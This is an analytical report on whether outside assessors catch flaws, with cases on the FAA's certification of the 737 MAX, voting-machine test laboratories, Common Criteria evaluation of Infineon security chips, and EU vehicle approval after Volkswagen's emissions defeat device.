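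The committee also reported cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one over lightning protection on the 787. More expertise in the agency would have made little difference in such cases. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

### How Boeing and the FAA replied

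Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had followed the rules for deciding that the MAX did not need an entirely new certificate. However, it questioned whether the aircraft met several other regulations, including one on stall tests, and asked the FAA to check.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The team disagreed because the MAX's version differed in important ways. In May 2019, Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, acknowledged to the committee that MCAS should have been classed as critical to safety, which would have brought it more scrutiny.

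Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft complied with regulations. The committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needed repair.

### The redesign and the board that reviewed it

The FAA described its Technical Advisory Board as independent, but it was independent only in that it worked separately from the office that certifies Boeing's aircraft and its members did not normally certify the MAX. Eight of its 12 listed members were FAA employees when it began. The other four came from NASA, the US Air Force and a research centre in the same government department as the FAA.

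The board's expertise suited the problem much better. One member was the FAA's chief specialist in aircraft software, who had helped to develop DO-178C. Another was a psychologist and former airline captain who had studied pilots' reactions to unexpected events and had designed training for runaway stabilizers. When the board's pilots tried the original MCAS in a simulator with a false high reading, they had to use the electric switches repeatedly and with considerable attention to keep control.

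The FAA Technical Advisory Board describes several new protections. The software now compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and switches MCAS off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also uses the middle of three values: the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading and its own previous result. If the left vane jumps to 74.5 degrees while the right vane and the previous result are both at 5 degrees, the software uses 5. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can no longer move the stabilizer so far that the elevator cannot overcome it.

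These changes correct the requirements as well as the code. The last two would help even if the first two failed, much as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks protected patients from an undiscovered software fault. The board set 11 tasks for Boeing and the FAA to complete before the aircraft returned to service. In November 2020, it concluded that the design was safe and complied with the regulations.

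### Reform and the workforce since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes a section strengthening the FAA's oversight of individual delegated engineers. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, the agency put this section into its formal procedures in fiscal year 2025, roughly four years after the law. The new procedures include clearer ways to identify and deal with interference in delegated engineers' work. They address the pressure that the committee and the international team described, but they are too recent to know whether engineers now speak more freely to the FAA.

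The agency also plans to employ more engineers. It hired 60 in fiscal year 2025 and planned to hire 90 in 2026. Over the ten years to 2035, it expects to hire an average of 75 a year and lose 66, for a net gain of about 90. The FAA says it has added systems engineers to help oversee delegation, and that new kinds of aircraft will require more expertise in software assurance and automation. But the recruitment payments it lists, of up to $25,000, are for inspectors rather than engineers. The plan does not give the number of software or human factors specialists, so it is unclear whether the shortage the international team described has eased.

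The FAA may not fully know its own staff's skills either. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in *Aviation Safety* (2020), published the same month as the board's report, that FAA managers assessed their staff's skills office by office. Nobody regularly assessed which skills the safety workforce as a whole lacked. GAO recommended that the FAA do this for its inspectors and engineers, and the FAA agreed.

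The recommendation was still open in December 2025, five years later. The FAA had told GAO about a process for finding gaps in its inspectors' skills, but GAO was still waiting to hear from the Aircraft Certification Service, which employs the engineers who assess designs such as the MAX. A second recommendation, to regularly review whether training as a whole teaches the necessary skills, was also open.

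By 2020 the FAA had named "systems thinking" as a skill its engineers need. Assessors needed something close to this skill to connect one faulty vane with a moving stabilizer and an overloaded crew. Without an assessment across the whole service, the agency cannot reliably know how many of its engineers have the skill or which offices lack it. The delay does not mean that the engineers are incompetent, and their managers may know their abilities well.

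## Test laboratories for US voting machines

Many of the assessors in the 737 MAX case worked for the manufacturer. Outside laboratories assess American voting machines, but the manufacturers still hire them. Until 2006 the National Association of State Election Directors approved these laboratories, which tested machines against voluntary federal standards. *Citing problems, U.S. bars lab from testing electronic voting*, a New York Times report from January 2007, said that manufacturers had always paid for the tests and that little had become public about any flaws. CIBER (2006), one of the laboratories, marked its report on a voting machine "Proprietary". Voters and outside researchers therefore had little way of knowing what a laboratory had tested.

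### The Ciber case

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made a new federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), responsible for accrediting laboratories. Its permanent programme was not ready by 2006, so the EAC offered interim accreditation to the existing laboratories. In July it sent an assessor, Steven Freeman, to Huntsville, Alabama, to examine Wyle Laboratories and Ciber. Wyle tested the machines that voters used. Ciber tested the software that counties used to set up elections and combine the results. It had also taken over the review of the voting machines' source code.

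Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, found that Ciber had written quality procedures the year before but did not follow them. Its reports described the testing in so little detail that a reader could not tell whether Ciber had completed it. Comparing the two laboratories' reports showed that neither had run some tests, because each expected the other to run them.

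Ciber also had no standard test methods. It used the vendor's own tests or wrote new ones for each product, so a vendor's misreading of a requirement could be repeated in the test. For example, a vendor that overlooked damaged ballots might supply a test with only clean ones. The head of Ciber's testing unit, a small branch office of a large company, told Freeman that the company did not allow enough staff time for quality management.

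The EAC delayed Ciber's application, so Ciber could not approve new systems in most states. A second assessment in December did not resolve the application. In February 2007, the EAC's executive director sent Ciber a list of 31 items, a few of which needed no action (Wilkey, 2007). The EAC wanted records showing that engineers were qualified before they signed off on tests, proof that Ciber had validated its test methods, and a method for testing security. Ciber had said it was unaware of many of the requirements because it expected Wyle to cover them.

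The public learned of the problem only in January 2007, about six months after the first assessment and two months after a congressional election. New York had a $3 million contract with Ciber, and a consultant hired by the state had already complained in September that Ciber's security test plan lacked methods for most requirements. Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing* reports that the EAC had declined to give its audit even to New York officials. Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007) defended the agency, saying that Ciber had not supplied all the necessary information and that the EAC was still reviewing its application. This was true, but states relying on Ciber's work needed to know what the assessor had found.

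In June 2007 the EAC ended Ciber's application because the company had not reported the departure of key staff, including the manager of its voting programme, who had moved to Wyle. Ciber applied again under the permanent programme, and assessors visited in December. Several of the corrective actions it then listed were new passages in its quality manual or changes to its audit schedule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology judged Ciber competent in June 2008 (NIST 2008), and the EAC later accredited it. Ciber's testing may well have improved, but a revised manual is weak evidence that it did.

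### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine three voting systems that the state had already certified. David Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes how the university organised the work. Wagner, of Berkeley, led the teams that read the source code and documents. Matt Bishop, of Davis, led the accessibility review and the red teams, which attacked the systems to find weaknesses.

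| System | Source-code reviewers | Red team | Example of a weakness | Limit on electronic machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold | 6 | 8, shared with Hart | A virus could spread from one machine across a county | One per polling place |
| Hart InterCivic | 4 | 8, shared with Diebold | Someone who connected to a machine could alter its software | None |
| Sequoia | 8 | 8 | Attackers could easily get round the cryptography protecting the results | One per polling place |

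The Sequoia code report is dated 20 July, seven weeks after the review began on 31 May. Bishop said the study's major problem was time, in a passage that Schneier quotes in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. The teams probably missed some faults, but Bishop (2007) reported in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that they could compromise all three systems. The Sequoia code reviewers, including Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), found significant weaknesses throughout that system.

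An attacker who had a few minutes alone with one Diebold voting machine could install a virus that could spread to every machine in the county. After the election, the machine's memory card would carry the virus to the county's central computer, which would then copy it onto the cards for the next election.

In early August Bowen withdrew approval of the systems, then approved them again with conditions. Counties could use only one Diebold or Sequoia electronic machine in each polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities to vote unaided, and had to audit the results closely. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Hart's system had less stringent audit requirements and no limit on the number of machines.

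### What the university teams had that the laboratories lacked

Ciber had also reviewed source code, so access to it cannot explain the difference. But the laboratories were checking whether a system met the federal standards, which for source code included rules on comments and module length. A reviewer can confirm that a program follows these rules without asking how someone might use it to change votes, which is the question the university teams started from.

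They could also follow an attack through the whole system. Freeman had found that Wyle tested each voting machine only up to its boundaries and usually did not operate the county software. The Diebold virus crossed this boundary twice, so two laboratories could each have done their part well and still missed it.

The university reviewers specialized in computer security, whereas Freeman thought Wyle needed to develop more aggressive security testing and suggested that Ciber might find security expertise elsewhere in its company. The university also worked for the state, so the vendors could not take their business elsewhere if they disliked the results. California changed the method, scope, staff and client at once, so we cannot tell from its review which change mattered most. Ciber's engineers might have achieved little with a wider assignment if they had no more skill, and security experts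 might have missed the virus if they had examined only the voting machine.

The vendors objected that the tests were unrealistic. The red teams deliberately ignored the precautions officials take in a real election, such as locking up machines, putting seals on them and watching the polling place. Each vendor had 30 minutes to reply at a public hearing. Diebold used about five, according to *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems* on the campaigning website The Brad Blog.

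The vendors were right that a successful attack in a laboratory does not show that anyone could carry it out unnoticed in an election, or that anyone had. Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, replied that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in security mechanisms did not work properly, and that protecting the systems in practice would probably be very hard. Officials also cannot design a precaution against a weakness they do not know about. If they believe that cryptography protects the results, they may guard the memory cards less carefully.

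### Two decisions about each laboratory

The permanent programme, which took effect in January 2007, divides the assessment of laboratories between two agencies. The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is part of NIST, examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and test methods against the ISO/IEC standard for laboratories and a handbook on voting systems. NVLAP returns after a year and then every two years. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) separately checks for conflicts of interest, financial stability and proper record-keeping, and its commissioners vote on whether to accredit the laboratory. Under its *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), the EAC no longer grants waivers for conflicts of interest.

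The EAC reviews the test plan, the individual tests and the evidence from them before it approves a laboratory's report. It publishes reports such as SLI Compliance's *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026). Publication is a useful check on assessors because outsiders can look for gaps in the testing. If Ciber's and Wyle's reports had been public, anyone could have noticed how little Ciber's described. But a report can list a security test without showing whether the tester had the skill to find a fault.

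The new system identified a weak laboratory within two years. In August 2008 NVLAP told SysTest Labs of Denver that unqualified staff had run some tests and that the company had not properly documented or validated its methods, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008). NVLAP also objected to a manufacturer's role in the testing. The EAC suspended SysTest on 31 October, four days before the presidential election, and lifted the suspension in March 2009, according to its *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories*.

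The press reported NVLAP's findings the same month, whereas it had taken much longer to learn of Ciber's problems. But NIST had recommended SysTest for accreditation in early 2007 after what it called a comprehensive technical evaluation. Either the evaluation missed the problems or the problems developed soon afterwards, so the return visits were at least as important as the first one.

Federal law has also adopted part of California's method. According to PolicyRisk's *§20971 Certification and Testing of Voting Systems* (2026), which reproduces the statute, the EAC's programme must now include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. The value of these tests will depend on who does them and how much time they have.

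### The second-generation guidelines

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify a system to them until July 2025, when it approved Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) listed 88 entries in early 2026, 86 of them certified to older standards. By that autumn, four systems had met the new guidelines. One was VotingWorks' VxSuite, which became the first open-source voting system to receive federal certification after a process of nearly two years.

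Pro V&V in Huntsville and SLI Compliance in Colorado, the successor to SysTest, do all this testing. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) lists eight systems in the queue in November 2026, four at each laboratory, with seven of the eight seeking certification to the new guidelines. The manufacturer ES&S was using both laboratories for different versions of one system, so a manufacturer can still switch if it dislikes a laboratory. But with only two laboratories, it has less opportunity to look for a lenient one. Suspending either laboratory would also be disruptive, because the other would have to take on its work.

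### The dispute over expired certificates

Some critics claim that the laboratories lost their accreditation years ago because the EAC did not renew their certificates on time. In November 2025, plaintiffs contesting a statewide result in Texas argued on similar grounds in *Huggins et al v Nelson* that every ballot in 252 of the state's 254 counties was illegal. In *Request for Information into VSTL Accreditation and Certification of ES&S Voting Systems* (February 2026), Frank Antenori, who chaired the board of supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, argued that federal law requires renewal every two years and asked the Director of National Intelligence to investigate.

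The critics have a point about the paperwork. The EAC's old manual limited accreditation to two years, ending on the date shown on the certificate. In July 2021 the EAC replaced this rule with periodic reassessment and removed expiry dates from the certificates. But the limit came from the manual, not the statute. Under the statute, only a vote of the commissioners can revoke a laboratory's accreditation, and they have never voted to revoke Pro V&V's. In March 2026 all four commissioners voted to ratify past certificates as properly signed. The dispute has little to do with how well the laboratories find faults.

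One member of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) left in April 2026, and President Trump removed the other three on 9 July, according to Huseman (2026), in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*. The staff can still certify voting systems, and they certified VxSuite in September. However, they cannot accredit a new laboratory, revoke an existing accreditation or update the guidelines, among other things, according to the EAC's *Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026).

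Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that earlier gaps in the membership of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) caused notable delays in accrediting laboratories. The EAC had no commissioners from December 2011 to January 2015, and it accredited the laboratory Pro V&V the next month.

### Faults found since the reforms

Outside researchers have continued to find serious faults in certified systems. In 2021 the computer scientists Alex Halderman and Drew Springall, working as experts in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines, reported ways to install malicious software on a Dominion device that prints voters' ballots. In June 2022 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed nine vulnerabilities in the device but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

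The EAC had certified the affected version in January 2019, twelve years after the new accreditation programme began. Dominion commissioned a review from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which judged the attacks impractical if officials followed normal security procedures. Vendors had made essentially the same objection in California. In March 2023, the EAC certified a later version with changes to address the vulnerabilities.

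Dominion's device had passed tests against the 2005 guidelines, so its faults are only indirect evidence about version 2.0 of the guidelines. To test the newer version fairly, independent specialists would need several months with the systems certified since July 2025. They could start with VxSuite without the manufacturer's permission, because VotingWorks publishes its source code.

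## Security laboratories and the flawed Infineon chips

American voting-machine laboratories had little expertise in computer security, but the laboratories that evaluate security chips specialise in attacking them. These chips hold secret keys in bank cards, passports and laptops, and are meant to protect the keys even from a thief who has the chip. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, calls the laboratories highly skilled and their top-level evaluations the most thorough that exist. Yet the laboratories passed chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that had two serious flaws, both of which outside researchers found without seeing the source code.

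### How Common Criteria certification works

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which describes the product and lists the security claims to check. It gives this and supporting evidence to a private laboratory, which checks the claims, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). A national agency then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Germany's agency is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body), and France's is ANSSI.

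The manufacturer's security target limits what the laboratory examines. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory and explains that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, without the features that the manufacturer left outside the evaluation's boundary. The security target for one certified network camera assumed that attackers could never connect a device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the network connection.

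Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined more evidence in more depth, not that the product has more security features. From EAL4 upwards, the manufacturer must show the evaluators the source code. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the manufacturer chose some requirements beyond those of that level.

Vulnerability analysis has a separate grade, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lower grades, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit them. At AVA_VAN.5 they carry out their own methodical analysis, and the product must resist attackers with "high attack potential". Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A pass at the top grade means the evaluators found no practical attack,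 which is weaker than showing that none exists.

### ROCA and the predictable primes

To make a key for RSA, a widely used form of encryption, a chip picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them. Anyone may know the product, which is part of the public key, but the primes must stay secret. The usual way to find a prime is to test random numbers until one is prime, which is slow on a smartcard. Infineon's software library used a shortcut called Fast Prime.

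In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that all the library's primes had the same form:

```
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

M is the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for every key of a given size. "Mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a differ from one prime to the next.

Dividing the library's primes by 11 reveals part of the pattern. Because 11 is a factor of M, the remainder depends only on the power of 65537, and successive powers leave remainders that alternate between 10 and 1. All the library's primes therefore leave a remainder of 1 or 10, while ordinary large primes leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often. The product of two of the library's primes also leaves 1 or 10, so the pattern is visible in the public key. An ordinary key has a one in five chance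 of leaving 1 or 10 too, but a test that uses all the factors of M together gives practically no false alarms and takes microseconds on a laptop.

The form also makes the primes much easier to guess. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits, but only 99 of them are unpredictable. An older technique, Coppersmith's method, can calculate a prime from about half of its bits, so an attacker can guess the prime's remainder when divided by M and calculate the prime from that. For a 2048-bit key, the obvious version of this attack needs about 2^255 guesses. Nemec and colleagues found that a smaller number in place of M still gave enough information, which cut the guesses to about 2^34, or 21 billion.

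| Key size (bits) | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 3 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4096 | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

The average time and cost are half of these. Attackers can also split the work, so 1,000 cores would break any 2048-bit key within about seven weeks. Nemec and colleagues broke real 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, and extrapolated the 2048-bit figure from the time each guess took. They named the attack ROCA and estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

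Estonian citizens could sign documents and vote online with their identity cards, which used 2048-bit keys. In a random sample of about 130,000 citizens, 55% had vulnerable keys, as did all 4,414 sampled e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity). A $40,000 attack on one card is too expensive for ordinary theft but affordable for someone who wants to impersonate a minister. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials had found no sign of identity theft.

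Infineon had known about the flaw since February. An Austrian notice about it went to all EU members in June, but Estonia did not learn that it was affected until early September, shortly before local elections. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) found in *sec-certs* that the notice named two other products and the company that had built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, so Estonian officials could not easily have recognised from the notice that their card was affected.

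### How certified chips came to contain the flaw

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the idea behind Fast Prime, the flawed function, to 2000 and says Infineon began using it about ten years later, after thorough reviews. BSI certified the function as part of the library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* links ROCA to several Infineon certificates, including one from 2014 with the grades EAL5+ and AVA_VAN.5.

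It is less clear who read the code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as object files, which are compiled code that is hard for people to read. Roche says that laboratories do see the source code. Both could be right if a company that builds a card on an Infineon chip gets only object files, while the laboratory that evaluates the chip for Infineon sees the source. The Common Criteria rules for EAL4 and above suggest that at least one laboratory had the source.

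Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without the source code or the object files. They started from an earlier study of large numbers of keys, in which the remainders after dividing the keys by small primes were unevenly distributed. A laboratory with a few thousand keys from the chip could have run the same check in an afternoon, but someone would have had to think of it. The evaluating laboratory's detailed report is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what it checked.

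The security company RSA argued in *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017) that the flaw was subtle and that Infineon had probably been diligent. This is fair about the attack, which took considerable ingenuity, but less convincing about the weakness. Nemec and colleagues noticed that Fast Prime resembled a published method for smartcards. The published method picks a new random number where Infineon always used 65537, and it does not have this weakness. An evaluator who compared the two would have had a good reason to ask how the constant affected the primes.

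### EUCLEAK

Infineon's library also had a flaw in its code for a different type of signature, ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number called a nonce. Anyone who learns the nonce can calculate the private key from the signature with simple arithmetic. To sign, the chip has to calculate the nonce's inverse, and Infineon's software did this with a long series of divisions. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved, so the timing leaked information about the nonce.

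Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying the nonce by a random number, or mask. But the mask was so short that a computer could find it by trying the possible values.

Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, found the leak by holding a probe near a chip and recording its electromagnetic signals. He started with a programmable smartcard that let him choose the keys, then applied what he had learned to a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The work took two years, with long breaks.

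Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. He lists 77 certification reports for Infineon chip families from 2010 to 2024, plus 27 reports on minor updates. The evaluations were at AVA_VAN.5, except those of security chips for computers, which were at AVA_VAN.4.

The attack is much harder to use than ROCA, which needs only a public key:

- The attacker needs the device for a few minutes and has to open its case, then reseal it if the owner is not to notice.
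- The equipment costs about €10,000, and the attacker needs specialised skills and software.
- Each online account has its own key, so the attacker has to make separate recordings for each.
- Where the device is a second step after a password, the attacker needs the password too.

Roche advises people to keep using an affected YubiKey rather than go without one, because its main purpose is to stop remote attackers who steal passwords.

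Roche told Infineon, Yubico, BSI and ANSSI about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, confirmed that the whole series was vulnerable. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and made the switch for new devices in May, but owners cannot update old ones. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that the flaw affected all its security chips with the library. In July it said that it had a working patch with a longer mask and offered Roche a patched chip to test. He declined because he could not verify the change without the source code, and left the testing to the laboratories.

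Both agencies met Roche before he published. BSI said in mid-September that the German identity card was not vulnerable. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some other BSI-certified products apparently were vulnerable and needed new software and a new certification. Neither agency appears to have explained publicly why the evaluations missed the leak.

### Which explanations fit the two flaws

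Generating keys and signing are central functions of a security chip, and both were in the library that the laboratories evaluated. A narrow scope therefore does not explain either case, although scope is a real weakness of Common Criteria, as the network camera shows.

The flaws spread through the reuse of earlier certificates. When a company builds a passport on a certified chip, its laboratory checks that the passport uses the chip correctly and relies on the chip's certificate for the rest. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to map these links among 5,394 certified products and found that 62% of smartcards reused parts of another certified product. The product with the widest reach was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. Directly or indirectly, 77 other certified products relied on it.

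Reusing a chip's evaluation is sensible, because a laboratory that re-examined every chip from scratch would spend most of its time repeating work. However, the evaluation has to be correct and recent. Germany and the Netherlands require a new evaluation of the oldest part every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found references to older certificates in 23% of German products of this kind, 19% of French ones and 1% of Dutch ones, though some reassessments may be unpublished. Stricter enforcement would probably not have exposed either flaw, since evaluators had examined Infineon's library many times.

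The number of evaluations is misleading for the same reason. If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the EUCLEAK leak, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 1.7%. With a 10% chance each, it would be about 1 in 4,600. Either every evaluation had a very small chance of finding the leak, or the evaluations were far from independent.

The evaluations of the library were probably not independent. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues report that the same laboratory usually does a product's first certification and its later re-evaluations, partly because the documents are confidential. A team that has already accepted a calculation as safe has little reason to re-examine it, particularly if the code has not changed. The certification reports name the laboratories, so someone could count how many different teams examined the library, but nobody appears to have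 published such a count.

A different team might also have missed the leak, because specialists generally thought that this way of calculating an inverse was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that called it safe because nobody had published an attack on it. Patel points out that evaluators can follow prescribed steps to test a function, but not to find an unknown flaw. For that, they look for possible weaknesses, form hypotheses and test them. If everyone in the field has the same wrong belief, skilled evaluators will tend to leave out the same hypothesis, and an eightieth evaluation will add little to the first.

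Confidentiality made the flaws harder for outsiders to find, so few people had a chance to correct the laboratories. Roche needed two years partly because he had to work out Infineon's method from electromagnetic signals instead of reading it in the source code. Manufacturers argue, correctly, that secrecy also slows down criminals. But the laboratories had the code, so secrecy cannot explain why they missed the leak.

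Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues also see a conflict of interest in manufacturers paying the laboratories, which could plausibly lead the laboratories to search less thoroughly for flaws. Patel cites a certified payment terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. A determined evaluator might well have tried this attack. But there is no published evidence that a laboratory noticed either Infineon flaw and kept quiet, and the academic specialists who overlooked the EUCLEAK leak had no manufacturer to please.

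### Certificates and known vulnerabilities

Two flaws from one manufacturer are too few to judge certified products in general. The sec-certs project, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, collects Common Criteria documents and matches certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In their 2023 paper, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues found at least one known vulnerability in 362 of 5,356 certified products (7%). The true share is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database. But some matches are wrong, or concern parts of a product that the laboratory did not have to examine.

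Researchers disclosed 59% of the vulnerabilities after the product's certification and 41% before it. The laboratory did not necessarily miss the flaws disclosed before certification, because the manufacturer may already have fixed them. In at least one case, however, an update three years after certification repaired three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. In other updates, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the scope of the certificate, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

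The project also tested whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer vulnerabilities. The correlations run from -1 to 1, and a negative number means that products with higher grades did better:

| Grade | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) | -0.02 | -0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | -0.08 | -0.34 |

Products with higher grades had almost as many known vulnerabilities, but less severe ones. This is modest evidence that deeper evaluation helps. The difference could also arise because manufacturers seek high grades for simpler products, or because companies willing to pay for a strict evaluation already write better software.

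These figures leave out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. Only 23 smartcard certificates were linked to any vulnerability, 16 of them to ROCA. The products with the strictest evaluations therefore have the least public data about their flaws.

### The European scheme and the competence of evaluators

The European Union has been replacing its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a shared one, the EUCC, which began to apply in February 2025. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and the high level covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. Every laboratory needs accreditation against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories. To work at the high level, it also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority, which interviews its staff and reviews a pilot evaluation. Laboratories that test smartcards must meet further requirements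 for equipment and knowledge of attacks.

This is a much closer check of competence than most assessors in other industries face, because the authority judges technical work on a real product. The authority should notice if a laboratory lacks the skill or equipment for the job, but it is less likely to notice a mistake that its own experts share.

Peer assessment has the same limitation. Bodies that issue certificates at the high level must be assessed by their counterparts in other countries at least every five years. Such an assessment can reveal an agency that accepts weak reports. But BSI certified Infineon's chips and ANSSI certified the Estonian card that used one, so French assessors visiting BSI, or German ones visiting ANSSI, would probably not have questioned the library.

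ISO/IEC 19896-3 describes the knowledge, skills, experience and education that Common Criteria evaluators need. It is far more specific than ISO/IEC 17025. But an evaluator who knew every published attack on ECDSA could still have missed EUCLEAK, because nobody had published it yet.

Agencies could instead pay a second team, unconnected to the first laboratory, to examine the same chip and source code under a confidentiality agreement. Doing this for every product would be too expensive. But Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues found that more than a tenth of all certified products rely on about a dozen chips, so agencies could start with those.

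## European vehicle approval, from diesel software to Tesla's driver assistance

In the EU, type approval is the permission a national authority grants for a vehicle model or component before sale. The authority makes the decision, but a testing organisation called a technical service often runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them in the manufacturer's own laboratory. The manufacturer pays and may apply in any member state. Once one authority has approved a model, the others normally have to accept it, much as national agencies usually accept each other's certificates for security chips.

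Mutual recognition of approvals spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests in 27 countries, but it also lets authorities compete for their business. A strict authority can lose applicants to a lenient one, as a strict notified body can. It also has little power over cars that another country approved. In 2016 Germany accused Fiat of selling diesel cars that cut back their emission controls after 22 minutes, about two minutes longer than the official test. Italy disagreed, and Germany could not simply withdraw the approval because Italy had issued it.

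### The software that recognised the test

For years, new cars in the EU took their emissions test on rollers in a laboratory. The test followed a fixed sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes, so engineers knew in advance what the car would be doing. Volkswagen installed software, which regulators call a defeat device, that checked for signs of a test, such as the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully when the signs matched a test and cut them back on the road.

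The test results were accurate, and any laboratory that repeated the test would have got similar numbers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University instead fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on American roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015, after more than a year of questions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

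The researchers did not need to read any code, but reading it can also reveal a defeat device. Moritz Contag and colleagues, from universities in Bochum and San Diego, later collected about 900 versions of engine-control software. By then they knew what to look for, and they used static analysis, the method the FDA's laboratory applied to infusion pumps, to find a probable defeat device in more than 400 of them.

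A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the EU's ban on defeat devices, and that no national authority had searched for one before the Volkswagen scandal. The authorities relied on the laboratory test, although the European Commission's own research centre had reported much higher emissions on the road in 2011. In 2013 the centre warned that a modern car could detect a test. The committee accused the Commission and the member states of maladministration, but found no evidence that they had known what Volkswagen was doing.

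Lack of expertise is therefore only part of the explanation. The EU's scientists had the right equipment and years of data, but the authorities that approved the cars did not act on the data.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, was meant to strengthen oversight of vehicle approval, though manufacturers can still choose which country approves their cars. Member states must test a sample of cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Approval authorities and technical services also have a right to see the software and algorithms they consider necessary for their work. Separate rules added an on-road emissions test.

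The right to see software helps an authority only if it has people who can understand the software, and the regulation does not set a minimum number of them.

### Toyota's throttle and the borrowed engineers

In the United States, which has no type approval for cars, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, but some critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how much air enters the engine.

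NHTSA did not have the specialists to settle the question, so it borrowed engineers from NASA. Over about ten months, they examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested the hardware for faults such as electrical interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings in the complaints, but that this did not prove that none existed.

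This caution was justified. At a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash, a software expert who had studied Toyota's code for much longer testified that a corrupted memory value could stop a critical task and leave the throttle open. The jury found Toyota liable. The verdict suggests that ten months was too short for a full search, though it doesn't prove that the fault caused that crash or any other.

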